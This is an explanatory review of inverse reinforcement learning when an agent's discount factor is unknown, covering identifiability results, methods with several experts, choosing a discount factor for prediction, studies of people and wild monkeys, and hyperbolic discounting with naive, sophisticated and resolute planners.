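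The trajectory formula would fit the soft-optimal agent's choices exactly, but with a γ of about 0.42 and a reward of about 2.1. Zheng adds that the formula also allows for an agent that doesn't discount at all, in an environment where rewards lose nine tenths of their size at each step. The estimated γ would then describe the environment and contain no information about the agent's patience. For the monkeys, Zheng uses a policy that doesn't change with time, because their environment doesn't change either, and accepts that the calculated visits are then only approximate.

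### Several agents with one reward

Another way to separate the reward from γ is to observe behaviour under the same reward but different discount factors. Cao and colleagues proved that an analyst who knows two distinct discount factors and sees the soft-optimal behaviour under each can determine the reward up to a constant. They also proved this for behaviour in sufficiently different environments.

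Their earlier formula explains why a second discount factor helps. The reward must fit the first policy at γ₁ and the second at γ₂, so for every state and action

$$\log\pi_1(a|s)+v_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)v_1(s')=\log\pi_2(a|s)+v_2(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)v_2(s')$$

With n states and k actions in each, this gives nk equations for 2n unknown values. If k is at least 2, there are at least as many equations as unknowns. In an endless process, adding the same constant to every reward never changes the behaviour, so that constant remains unknown.

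In the waiting example, suppose that two agents face the same prize, R, and that the analyst knows their discount factors, 0.9 and 0.3, but not R. The first agent waits 67% of the time and the second 25%. Their log-odds of waiting, 0.7 and −1.1, differ by (0.9 − 0.3)R, so R must be 3. The reward for taking must then exceed the reward for waiting by 2. The analyst can't tell from the choices whether these two rewards are 1 and −1 or 5 and 3, because the agents never return to the starting state and so only the difference affects what they choose there. The theorem needs a condition on the transition probabilities to rule out this kind of ambiguity.

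Researchers rarely know two discount factors in advance, because an engineer can set them for a machine but a psychologist can't set a person's patience. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* considers the more realistic case in which the observed agents share one reward function but each has an unknown γ. Assuming a shared reward is another exclusion restriction. If some of the clinicians in the paper's example dislike a side effect more than others do, that difference in taste may appear in the results as a difference in patience.

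The paper's argument that this might work again compares the number of equations with the number of unknowns. If the reward depends only on the state, then for any proposed set of discount factors, K experts choosing among k actions give K × k equations per state. The K + 1 unknowns per state are the reward and one value for each expert. With two actions, two experts give four equations for three unknowns, and three experts give six equations for four unknowns. As the number of experts grows, a wrong set of discount factors becomes less likely to satisfy all the equations.

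To check, the researchers designed three small problems, each with three experts. In one, the experts weigh the size of a reward against the chance of getting it. In another, they choose between a small reward nearby and a large one far away, and in the last they risk falling off a cliff on the way to a large reward. The researchers then tried every combination of the three experts' discount factors from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, about a million combinations, and asked whether any reward function would reproduce all three policies. In each problem, such a reward function existed only for the true discount factors.

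With one expert removed from the first problem, every pair of discount factors passed. Each pair had its own reward function, unique up to a constant, and about 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks. There were four equations and three unknowns per state, but some of the equations followed from the others, so together they did not rule out any pair.

Adding experts doesn't always help either. Suppose that three experts with discount factors of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 face the prize of 3 in the waiting example, and wait 67%, 45% and 25% of the time. An analyst who assumes discount factors of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 can fit all three percentages exactly with a prize of 4.5 and a gap of 2.9 between taking and waiting. Each new expert adds one percentage and one unknown γ, so there are never enough percentages to determine all the unknowns. The error shows only when the delay changes. With a two-step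 delay, the most patient expert waits 61% of the time, but the analyst predicts 50%. Three experts were presumably enough in the paper because its problems have more states and more routes to the rewards.

The grid search also used the experts' exact policies. For practical use, the researchers built two algorithms, one for strict optimisers and one for soft-optimal agents. Both propose a set of discount factors, find the best reward for that set, and use the result to choose the next set. On the first problem, they needed fewer than 100 proposals, about a ten-thousandth of the work of the full search.

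The algorithm for strict optimisers extends Ng and Russell's margin rule by maximising the smallest margin across the states where the experts' policies can be told apart. Simply adding up all the experts' margins can assign the same γ to experts who behave differently. For soft-optimal agents, the researchers show that the usual shortcut of maximising the likelihood can fail when γ is unknown, and may return a reward that doesn't reproduce the experts' policies. Their algorithm for these agents therefore checks directly whether the predicted and observed feature totals agree within some tolerance. The tolerance allows more sets of discount factors than the exact equations would.

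The rewards these algorithms recovered mostly carried over well to new tasks, but the discount factors were less accurate. On the first problem, the algorithm for strict optimisers returned values of about 0, 0.35 and 1, which put the experts in the right order but didn't match their true discount factors. The order was also right on the other two problems. Results like this can support the claim that one clinician gives more weight to the long term than another, provided they share a reward, but not a claim about how much either of them discounts a benefit that comes a week later.

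### A discount factor chosen for prediction

An analyst who wants to predict behaviour, or reproduce it in a machine, may do better with a γ that differs from the agent's own. Xu and colleagues found that with limited data, a γ lower than the agent's often yields a policy closer to the agent's.

Suppose an analyst sees an agent's moves on a few squares of a large grid and wants to predict its moves everywhere else. If γ is 0.99, a reward can affect the best move dozens of steps away. Many very different maps of rewards will then fit the observed moves, and a mistake in one corner of the map can spoil predictions across the whole grid. With a lower γ, each reward mainly affects the moves near it, so a mistake mainly spoils predictions nearby. However, the model will miss cases in which the agent is heading for something far away.

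Xu and colleagues express this trade-off as a bound. Let γ₀ be the agent's true discount factor, γ the one used for learning, N the number of observed moves and R_max the largest possible reward. The loss is the most that the learned policy falls short of the agent's own policy in any state, judged by the agent's true reward and γ₀. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\underbrace{\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{2\delta}}}_{\text{too little data}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac{\gamma_0-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}}_{\text{too short a horizon}}$$

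|S| is the number of states and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that some allowed reward function would make optimal at γ. The part for too little data grows with γ and shrinks as observations accumulate. The part for too short a horizon falls to zero as γ approaches γ₀. An intermediate γ may therefore give the smallest total.

The bound is loose. With γ₀ at 0.99 and γ at 0.9, the horizon part alone is 90 times R_max, while the largest possible loss is 100 times R_max. An analyst can use the bound to explain the direction of the two effects, but not to choose γ.

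The argument also relies on the claim that the number of possible policies grows with γ, from one when γ is 0 to nearly all policies as γ approaches 1. This can't be true if the reward function is unrestricted, because the conversion formula gives a reward for any policy at any γ, including 0. Xu and colleagues restrict the rewards so that one action in each state has the highest immediate reward. To get a single policy at γ = 0, that action must also be the same under every allowed reward. The argument is therefore about the effect of a low γ when the set of rewards is limited, as it is in most practical algorithms.

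Their experiments are better evidence than the bound. They used two kinds of grid, one with rewards at a few goals and one with rewards that depend on nearby objects, and two versions of each. The agent's γ was 0.99. To choose a γ for learning, they used cross-validation, which means setting aside part of the data as a test. They drew 20 candidate values at random between 0 and 0.99, recovered a reward for each from 80% of the observed moves, and kept the candidate whose policy made the fewest mistakes on the other 20%. (For the maximum entropy method, they varied the number of steps the algorithm looked ahead instead.)

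In all four tasks, the policy learned with the chosen γ agreed with the agent's in more states than the policy learned with the true γ of 0.99. This comparison is fair, but no candidate was above 0.99, so it is not a finding that the best one was always below it. The chosen γ also did nearly as well as the one selected by comparing each candidate's policy with the agent's in every state.

The best γ was high with very few observations, fell sharply as the data increased, and then gradually rose again. A plain account of overfitting would predict only a rise. Xu and colleagues suggest that a long horizon is useful when almost nothing has been observed because it extends the few known moves to neighbouring squares. With plenty of data, their version of Ng and Russell's method made few mistakes even at a very low γ, since it could match the agent's action in each state.

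A γ chosen in this way doesn't measure the agent's patience. The simulated agent had a γ of 0.99 throughout, yet the chosen value fell and rose as the analyst collected more observations. Xu and colleagues judge the chosen γ only by the policy it produces. If an analyst used the method on a person and reported a γ of 0.8, the figure might reflect impatience, a small data set or both.

Testing on held-out choices from the same environment can show which values of γ predict well there, but it can't distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions there. In the waiting example, the patient and impatient explanations would predict choices with a one-step delay equally well, however many were tested. Measuring patience requires test choices with a different delay. With the two-step choice, a few dozen observations would usually be enough to reject one of the two explanations.

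## What have studies of people and monkeys found?

Three years before Giwa and Lee's work, *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) estimated rewards and discount factors together for people walking through a virtual room. Zheng later did the same for wild vervet monkeys. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied people crossing roads and overtaking cars. It gave everyone the same discount factor and instead estimated planning depth, the number of steps ahead that a person works out explicitly.

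| Study | Behaviour | Set in advance | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 25 students walking through a virtual room | How random choices are | A reward and a γ for each of three goals |
| Zheng | Wild monkeys collecting food, in 753 trials alone and 126 with a rival | How random choices are, and how much better a banana is than corn | Weights on food and distance, and γ |
| Kim and colleagues | 52 people crossing a road and 47 overtaking | γ = 0.99, and a list of possible planning depths | A reward, and a mix of depths for each state |

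### A discount factor for each goal

Zhang and colleagues asked participants to cross a room that they saw through a headset. A grey path led to the exit, and the room contained 12 blue spheres and 12 red cubes, which vanished when a participant touched them. In the four conditions, participants had to follow the path, follow it and avoid the cubes, follow it and collect the spheres, or do all three. Sounds marked each collision as good, bad or neutral, and nobody earned money. Each participant made four walks in each condition, with a new layout every time.

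An ordinary Markov decision process would need a separate state for every arrangement of objects around the walker. The researchers avoided this by valuing each object separately and adding up the results. If object m is d_m steps away after a move in direction a, then the move is worth

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_m r_m\,\gamma_m^{\,d_m(s,a)}$$

Each kind of object (spheres, cubes and the points that make up the path) has its own reward and its own γ. The walker is soft-optimal and chooses among 16 directions. Because participants meet the same kind of object at many distances, the researchers can separate γ from the reward, provided that a cube is equally undesirable wherever it stands.

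The table gives the average estimates for the condition in which participants did all three things. The rewards are shares that add up to 1, ignoring the minus sign for cubes. The last column assumes that a step is one square of the researchers' grid, 0.57 metres wide, or about a stride.

| Goal | Reward | γ | Distance at which half the weight remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect spheres | 0.18 | 0.77 | 1.5 m |
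| Avoid cubes | 0.42 | 0.68 | 1.0 m |
| Follow the path | 0.40 | 0.94 | 6.0 m |

On these averages, a cube matters 2.3 times as much as a sphere at close range. But the cube's influence fades faster with distance, so the sphere matters more beyond about 4 metres.

As expected, cubes had more weight in the rewards when participants had to avoid them, and spheres had more weight when participants had to collect them. Cubes kept some weight even when the instructions didn't mention them, perhaps because people are used to walking around real obstacles. The γ for the path stayed close to 1 in every condition. The other two varied, and the researchers say this variation is harder to interpret.

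Estimates for goals that were part of the task carried over well between conditions. The researchers took the cube values from the condition with path and cubes and the sphere values from the condition with path and spheres, and averaged the path values from both. Each of the six resulting numbers was within about 0.01 of the estimate from the condition with all three goals. Estimates for goals outside the task were not stable.

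Participants also differed from one another, sometimes taking very different routes through the same layout. A statistical test found differences in their rewards under the same instructions. The published standard errors imply that, in the condition with all three goals, the γ for cubes had a standard deviation of about 0.10 across participants, compared with 0.05 for spheres and 0.03 for the path. Some of this spread must be noise, because each estimate used only about 300 recorded moves.

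The researchers tested the model by fitting it to three of a participant's walks in a condition and using it to predict the fourth, which had a new layout. They measured the average angle between the predicted direction and the direction the participant took. Random guessing would give 90 degrees.

| Model | Path only | Path and cubes | Path and spheres | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and γ both estimated | 17.9° | 27.4° | 27.0° | 27.7° |
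| γ estimated, rewards set to 1, −1 or 0 | 17.7° | 27.7° | 30.0° | 29.8° |
| Reward estimated, γ = 0.99 | 18.2° | 27.6° | 28.6° | 31.6° |
| Reward estimated, γ = 0.5 | 21.5° | 36.0° | 34.2° | 39.1° |
| Reward estimated, γ = 0.1 | 31.7° | 39.4° | 36.2° | 41.4° |

Estimating γ instead of fixing it at 0.99 reduced the error by 4 degrees when there were three goals, but by less than 2 degrees in the other conditions. Fixing the rewards and estimating only γ worked almost as well as estimating both. Simulating walks across the whole room gave stronger evidence against γ = 0.99. With γ at 0.99, the number of spheres and cubes the simulated walkers hit didn't change as it should have with the instructions. The full model came closest to the human totals. An older method that didn't value objects separately had errors of 51 to 60 degrees, but it differed in too many ways for this to be evidence about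 γ.

These discount factors describe how an object's influence fades with distance. They are poor measures of patience, since the same person has three of them during a single walk. The formula also assumes that the walker will go straight to each object, but people steer around obstacles. Even a perfectly patient walker has little reason to react to a cube 3 metres ahead, because she can avoid it later. The formula can only represent this as a low γ for cubes. Zhang and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study suggesting that different circuits predict rewards over different time scales, so people may really have several discount factors. The walking data are consistent with that idea but don't test it.

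### Monkeys foraging alone

Zheng used data from a field experiment by Arseneau-Robar and colleagues, who placed five platforms in a pentagon, 5 metres apart, near a group of wild vervet monkeys. One platform held half a banana in a container, and the other four each held three kernels of dried corn. Monkeys could come and go freely, and Zheng analysed the 753 trials in which a single monkey visited all five platforms.

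In Zheng's model, a state consists of the monkey's current platform and the platforms that still have food. The reward for a move is

$$r = w_1\times\text{food}-w_2\times\text{distance}$$

The food value is 1 for the banana and 0.05 for corn, because the monkeys had preferred the banana 20 to 1 in separate tests. The distance is 5 metres to a neighbouring platform and 8.09 metres to any other. Zheng estimated the two weights and the discount factor γ, fitting the model separately for different starting platforms.

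The method that worked best gave a discount factor (γ) of 0.98 or 0.99 for every starting platform. For monkeys that started at the banana, the fit was still improving at 0.99, the highest value Zheng tried. Zheng concludes that monkeys foraging alone are very farsighted.

The reward for moving to corn could be negative, which was less expected. For monkeys that started next to the banana, w₁ was 10.6 and w₂ was 0.89. The reward was therefore 6.2 for moving to the banana (Zheng prints 6.8) and −3.9 for moving to corn on a neighbouring platform. The model implies that these monkeys preferred not to fetch the corn, although they fetched all of it.

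The negative number comes partly from the penalty for walking. The monkeys tended to keep their routes short and never went back to an empty platform, so the model needs a high penalty per metre. A 5-metre walk then carries a penalty of 4.4, while the corn at the end is worth only 0.5.

In Zheng's model, the monkey cannot leave, although a real monkey could if it disliked this trade-off. The modelled monkey can stay where it is, which carries a penalty, return to an empty platform, or go to the next corn, and the trial ends only when all the food is gone. Fetching the corn ends the trial with the smallest total penalty. Zheng suggests that this may be why the modelled monkey keeps foraging despite the negative reward.

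If the model included an option to leave, worth 0, then under the fitted rewards a monkey right next to the last corn platform would fetch the corn only 2% of the time. If real monkeys fetched it 95% of the time, the reward for doing so would have to be about +2.9. Estimating the actual reward would require data on monkeys that left early, but Zheng had removed 29 incomplete trials, including some in which the monkey didn't finish.

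The missing option may also have raised the estimate of γ. At γ = 0, the modelled monkey compares only the immediate penalties, 3.9 for walking to the last corn and 4.4 for walking to an empty platform, and chooses the corn 63% of the time. At γ = 0.99, it also takes into account that the corn would still be there after a wasted trip, so it almost always chooses the corn. Because no real monkey walked back to an empty platform, a high γ fits the data better, regardless of how the monkeys felt about waiting for food. If the reward for corn were clearly positive, even a very impatient monkey would avoid wasted trips, so the lack of such trips would be little evidence about γ.

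The order in which the monkeys took the food is better evidence about patience. A monkey that starts next to the banana can go around the pentagon in either direction. Both routes are 20 metres long, but one reaches the banana on the first move and the other on the last. Zheng's fitted model gives a 56% chance of setting off towards the banana and a 43% chance of setting off the other way. The difference in discounted reward between the two routes is

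$$0.95\,w_1\,(1-\gamma^3)$$

which is about 0.30 for a w₁ of 10.6 and a γ of 0.99. A w₁ of 1 and a γ of 0.88 would give the same 0.30. In every fit that Zheng reports, w₁ lies between 10 and 11, the range in which the search started, so the data may not have determined it. Zheng did try other starting values and found a negative reward for corn each time, but doesn't report how w₁ and γ changed.

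The model also leaves out each monkey's first choice of platform, and these choices fit badly with the idea that only the banana mattered. Only 15% of the trials started at the banana platform, compared with the 20% expected by chance, and 61% started at one of the two platforms farthest from it. Zheng notes that if all platforms were equally far from the monkey at the start, a model would favour visiting the banana platform first for any γ below 1. Other influences may explain the difference, such as the direction a monkey came from, its skill at opening the container, or which other monkeys were watching.

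Zheng's models predicted new trials only moderately well. On average, they gave a monkey's full sequence of moves a probability of about 8% when the monkey started on a corn platform and 3% when it started at the banana. If the monkey visited the remaining platforms in random order, each sequence would have a probability of 4%. The data suggest that monkeys that had already started foraging were in little hurry to reach the banana, but they don't support an estimate of γ as precise as 0.98 or 0.99.

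### Monkeys with a rival

In other trials, a second monkey joined in. Zheng kept 126 of the 299 trials with one rival and used each of them twice, once from each monkey's point of view. In the model, if both monkeys arrived at the same platform, the one with the higher social rank got all the food.

The transition probabilities accounted for the rival's moves. Zheng calculated these probabilities in three ways: from how often rivals had moved between platforms, by assuming the rival didn't think strategically, and by assuming the rival thought strategically but expected its opponent not to.

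| Assumption about the rival | γ of dominant monkeys | γ of subordinate monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Moves as often as in the data | 0.817 | 0.575 |
| Doesn't think strategically | 0.855 | 0.576 |
| Thinks one step strategically | 0.990 | 0.654 |

Subordinate monkeys had the lower γ under every assumption. On the 33 trials that Zheng set aside for testing, the second assumption worked best for dominant monkeys and the third for subordinates, so Zheng prefers to compare a γ of 0.855 for dominant monkeys with 0.654 for subordinates. Both are below the values for monkeys foraging alone.

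A lower γ could mean that the subordinate monkey is impatient, or that it expects the dominant monkey to take the food first. But the transition probabilities already include the chance that the dominant monkey will empty a platform. If those probabilities are accurate, this expectation shouldn't also lower γ, and any remaining discounting must have another cause.

These estimates probably aren't right, because the model leaves out much of the danger. Zheng removed all records of threats and retreats, for lack of information about how bad they were for the monkeys. Field observers also told Zheng that subordinates often stop foraging after a few platforms even when food is left, which makes an attack less likely. A danger missing from the transition probabilities could appear as a lower γ, as any constant risk of loss could. If monkeys with a rival are as patient as monkeys on their own,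 with a γ of 0.98, then the subordinates' γ of 0.654 implies an extra risk of about 33% per move. For dominant monkeys, the extra risk would be about 13%. Those risks are not implausible in a contest that is over in a few moves.

The estimates are also unreliable. For two of the three subordinate models, the fit was best at a γ of 0.01, the lowest value Zheng tried. The 0.575 and 0.576 in the table are just the values at which the search stopped. Dominant monkeys look either moderately or extremely farsighted, depending on how sophisticated their rivals' reasoning is assumed to be.

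Part of the problem is how the data represent staying on a platform. A monkey that took a long time to get the banana out of its container appears to have decided several times to stay. When one monkey's record ended before the other's, Zheng assumed the monkey with the shorter record had stayed where it was. In these models staying has no penalty, while walking has an immediate penalty and may bring the banana only later. A low γ is therefore one way to explain frequent staying. The same records may explain why corn again had a negative reward, even though a monkey could now avoid the walk without a penalty.

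The fitted model exaggerates this tendency. In one situation it predicts an 89% chance that a subordinate will stay, although subordinates on that platform stayed only a third of the time overall. Zheng describes the models that include a rival as prototypes and advises interpreting them cautiously.

An experiment could separate impatience from expected theft by removing the risk of theft. For example, researchers could use containers that open only for the subordinate, while the dominant monkey remains nearby. If the subordinate's γ rose to the level of a monkey foraging alone, expected theft would be the better explanation. Rank alone is a poor guide to temperament, because a monkey of middle rank can be dominant in one trial and subordinate in the next, depending on its rival.

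### Planning depth on the road

Kim and colleagues used two computer tasks. In one, 52 people had 30 seconds to get a figure across several roads. They earned points for progress and speed and were penalised if a car hit the figure. In the other, 47 people drove along a three-lane road with 35 other cars. They earned more points the faster they went, and 72% of their drives ended in a crash.

The driving data came from an earlier study by Sang Ho Lee and colleagues (2024), who had also analysed them with inverse reinforcement learning. According to Kim and colleagues, that study found that performance in the driving task correlated more strongly with self-reported impulsivity than traditional laboratory measures did. This finding concerns how well people drove and doesn't depend on a recovered reward or a discount factor.

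Kim and colleagues adapted adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the method that Fu, Luo and Levine had used for their four-legged robots. In that method, one neural network learns a reward that distinguishes the person's actions from those of a simulated agent. The agent learns to collect this reward, and so becomes harder to distinguish from the person. Kim and colleagues instead trained several agents with different planning depths on one shared reward, and used another network to mix the agents' policies in proportions that depended on the state. The depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for crossing, and 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds, for overtaking.

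They tested all models on road layouts and traffic scenarios that they had not used for fitting. Accuracy here is the share of a person's moves to which the model gave the highest probability.

| Model | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, without limited depth | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Several depths, same mix throughout an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
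| Several depths, mix depends on the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Plain imitation, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The full model predicted people's moves more accurately than the standard method, by about 10 percentage points in crossing and 9 in overtaking, but plain imitation was more accurate than both. In the overtaking tests, people kept the same speed and lane in 79.4% of moves, so a model that always predicted "do nothing" would have scored about as well as plain imitation and better than every model with a reward. When simulated agents played the tasks from start to finish, the full model's success rates were slightly closer to people's than those of plain imitation.

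Much of the gain came from using several agents, regardless of their planning depths. In one training run on the overtaking data, the standard method scored 62.4%. Mixing the agents in equal proportions in every state raised this to 68.8%, and letting the mix depend on the state raised it to 72.0%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore didn't require planning depth to vary with the state.

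The estimated depth also may not be the number of steps a person thinks ahead. In this method, it is the number of steps of simulated reward that an agent learns from directly. The agent uses a learned estimate for all later reward, and the researchers show that if this estimate were perfect, the depth would not affect, on average, what the agent learned. They call the depth a "proxy" for foresight and suggest testing it by putting people under time pressure.

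Barnes and colleagues (2024) used the same horizon for everyone in the Google Maps study. Kim and colleagues report that a horizon of ten steps predicted routes at least as well as an infinite one. This is useful to engineers because a shorter horizon can save computation. The result doesn't show that drivers think ten steps ahead, since a driver who planned the whole route could make the same choices.

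Kim and colleagues also compared the rewards recovered with and without a depth limit. For each person, they correlated the two rewards across all actions in the situations that person had faced. The average correlation was about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking. Repeating the method with a different random start gave correlations between 0.80 and 0.88, so limiting the depth changed the reward only slightly more than changing the random start did.

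The recovered reward does more than restate the policy, unlike the sceptic's logarithmic reward. In all ten kinds of situation the researchers compared in the crossing task, the recovered reward was higher for stepping forward than for standing still, even though people stood still more often in six of them. Someone who wants to cross but waits for a gap would produce this pattern.

However, the agreement between the two rewards is not evidence that either is correct. Both methods used a γ of 0.99, so if that value is wrong for a participant, it may have distorted both rewards in the same way. The researchers also gave the simulated agents extra rewards, such as a penalty for collisions, which the recovered reward doesn't include. They say they don't treat the recovered reward as the person's true reward or use it in other environments.

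In the crossing task, a γ of 0.99 per step represents different degrees of patience depending on whether the person is moving, because a step lasts 0.1 seconds if they stand still and 0.4 seconds if they move. The model therefore discounts later rewards by about 10% per second while a person waits at the kerb and about 2.5% per second while they walk.

### Anxiety, impulsivity and patience

If the estimated depth reflects something real about a person, it might be related to other measures of that person. Kim and colleagues tested two such links using the participants' questionnaire answers.

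The researchers expected anxiety to be related to how much a person's planning depth varied between situations. In the crossing task, more anxious people varied their depth less, with a correlation of −0.30. Chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 3% of the time. After the researchers adjusted for people's scores in the task, the correlation fell to −0.23, which could be due to chance (p = 0.108). They also found that the original correlation could arise even if people didn't adapt their depth to the situation and differed only in how often they used each depth overall.

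The other test measured the correlation between motor impulsivity, the tendency to act without thinking, and how much a person's depth changed near a car. In the crossing task the correlation was −0.18, or −0.25 after adjusting for task score, and neither figure was statistically significant. In the overtaking task it was 0.29, rising to 0.42 after the same adjustment (p = 0.003).

According to the researchers, people in general planned less deeply near cars when crossing and more deeply when overtaking, and impulsive people made both shifts more strongly. This would explain the opposite signs, which rule out the possibility that impulsive people simply look less far ahead near cars. However, only the overtaking result is statistically clear, and it relies on an unstable measure. When the researchers retrained the same model from a different random start, the new estimates of how people's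 planning depth changed near a car correlated only weakly with the old ones (0.17 to 0.28). They averaged three runs to reduce this noise, but the link still needs to be repeated with new participants before anyone relies on it.

Both groups also completed a delay discounting task, a standard test of patience. The crossing group, for example, made 20 choices between a smaller amount of money now and a larger amount later. Neither hypothesis involved these choices, though they measure something closer to γ than either questionnaire does. Because the model gives everyone a γ of 0.99, it can represent a difference in patience between two participants only as a difference in their rewards or planning depths.

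## What if the agent does not plan as the model assumes?

Suppose an agent chooses a reward of 5 now over a reward of 8 one step later, but chooses the 8 when both rewards are five steps further away. If the agent strictly prefers what it chooses, no constant γ can produce both choices. Preferring the 5 now requires 5 > 8γ, so γ must be below 0.625. With the extra five-step delay, the two rewards are worth 5γ⁵ and 8γ⁶. Dividing both by γ⁵ gives the same comparison as before, so the agent should still prefer the 5.

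Hyperbolic discounting can produce both choices. In its simplest form, a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + t). The 5 is worth 5 now, and the 8 is worth 4. If both are delayed by five more steps, the 5 is worth 0.83 and the 8 is worth 1.14. The first step of delay removes half of a reward's weight, but the sixth removes a seventh of what is left.

This change of mind is a preference reversal. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. Experimenters have observed such reversals in people. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) cites extensive research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes humans and other animals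 better than a constant γ does.

A constant γ is also the only kind of discounting that never leads to reversals, a result that Skalse and Abate credit to Strotz (1955) among others. The two rewards show why. Under the hyperbolic curve, one more step multiplies a reward's weight by 0.5 at first and by 0.86 five steps later. The ratio of 5 to 8 is 0.625, which lies between those numbers, so the order of the two rewards changes. The only way to rule this out for every pair of rewards is to multiply by the same number at every step. (The agent here applies the same curve afresh at every moment, unlike one that discounts for an uncertain risk and revises its beliefs.)

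An analyst who assumes a constant γ can still fit the choices by letting the reward depend on where the agent is. If γ is 0.9, the 8 is worth 7.2 one step away, which explains the distant choice but not why the agent takes the 5 in the near one. To explain the near choice, the analyst has to add a penalty of at least 2.2 for waiting. The penalty can apply only there, because in the distant choice it would make the 5 worth at least as much as the 8. The analyst would report that the agent dislikes waiting in one place but not in the other, when its rewards are the same in both.

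### Agents that foresee their own reversals

When preferences reverse, the plan that looks best today may not look best tomorrow. What the agent does depends on whether it expects to change its mind. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with the example of joining a gym. Buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the benefits one step after that give 30. The agent can instead go home for a reward of 0, either at the start or after buying the membership.

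With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so it seems worth doing. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is better. A "resolute" agent keeps to its original plan and exercises. A "naive" agent buys the membership because it expects to exercise, and then goes home. A "sophisticated" agent foresees that it wouldn't exercise, so it doesn't buy the membership. Skalse and Abate prove that these three ways of planning are equivalent if the agent discounts by a constant γ.

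The three agents have the same rewards and the same discount curve, but an analyst who assumed a constant γ would describe them very differently. If the analyst knows the rewards, the resolute agent looks patient, with a γ above about 0.59, and the sophisticated agent looks impatient, with a γ below that. No γ explains the naive agent, which pays for a membership and gets nothing from it. If the analyst has to estimate the reward for buying, they would conclude that the naive agent doesn't mind paying for a gym it never uses, because a strict optimiser that buys and then goes home can't have a negative reward for buying.

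A resolute agent can be even harder to fit. It may act differently in the same state at different times, because it follows the preferences it had at the start. Skalse and Abate show that in some environments no resolute policy depends on the current state alone. An analyst would then need a reward that depends on time as well as state. Naive and sophisticated agents always have a policy that depends only on the state, at least in environments where every episode must end.

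### Inferring temptation along with preferences

Instead of inventing rewards to account for reversals, an analyst can put the reversals into the behavioural model. Evans and colleagues did this for a simulated person looking for somewhere to eat. Their agent is soft-optimal, and the value of an action depends on how many steps ahead it lies in the agent's plan:

$$Q_d(s,a)=\frac{r(s,a)}{1+kd}+\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{d+1}(s',a')\big]$$

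Here d is the number of steps ahead, and k controls how steeply the agent discounts. Naive and sophisticated agents differ in how they predict their next action, a′. A naive agent predicts it from Q_{d+1}, as if it will always weigh rewards as it does now, while a sophisticated agent predicts it from Q₀, the values it will actually use when it gets there. Both agents use Q₀ to choose what to do now.

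In one example, Alice, a naive agent, sets out on the shortest path to a vegetarian café but turns off into a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to a branch of the same shop closer to her starting point. Beth, a sophisticated agent, has similar preferences but reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

Evans and colleagues then used Bayes' rule to infer from the paths the agent's rewards, its beliefs about which places were open, how steeply it discounted, how random its choices were, and whether it was naive or sophisticated. Each restaurant could have one reward on arrival and another a step later, so the model could represent food that is tempting now but less good afterwards.

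Alice's path implied either that her choices were very random or that she was naive. If she was naive, she must have valued the café more than a doughnut, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnut. If a noodle shop further along was closed, Beth might also have taken her path because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was shut. A single path wasn't enough to tell which explanation was right, but it did limit which combinations of rewards, beliefs and discounting were possible.

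In another example, the agent went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. A model without reversals concluded that the agent preferred doughnuts and treated the trip to the café as random. The researchers' model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, because the agent had taken a detour to avoid temptation.

They compared these inferences with those of human judges. In one experiment, 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's path after two earlier trips suggesting that the agent liked the café. The judges gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 71 people saw one of the paths without the earlier trips and wrote their own explanations. The same three kinds of explanation were most likely according to both the model and the judges, with false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation.

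The last experiment asked 50 people about the agent that had chosen doughnuts twice, and 54% thought it preferred the café. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but their margin of error of 7 percentage points includes an even split. The figure also isn't directly comparable with the model's 59%, which is a degree of confidence in that answer rather than the share of people who gave it. Still, roughly half the people inferred a preference that differed from the agent's most frequent choice, which the model without reversals could not do.

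Agreement with human judgments shows that the model's inferences are somewhat like people's, but it doesn't show that they correctly identify what anyone wants. The researchers drew the paths themselves, so there was no real Alice whose preferences they could check. They recommend finding other standards for judging such methods.

### What hyperbolic choices leave open

Even if an analyst knows the exact discount curve and whether the agent is naive or sophisticated, unlimited data may not reveal the reward. Skalse and Abate (2025) prove that for soft-optimal versions of both agents, one number per state remains free, just as it does with a constant γ. The rewards that fit the data no longer have a simple formula, but if every episode ends, the analyst can calculate them by working backwards from the end.

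Suppose the agent in the gym example is naive and soft-optimal, with σ = 1. It buys a membership 73% of the time, and when it has one, it exercises 27% of the time. The table shows two sets of rewards that produce exactly these percentages. Going home is worth 0 in both.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | +1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −2 |
| Benefits afterwards | 30 | 2 |
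| Best plan with a constant γ of 0.9 | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

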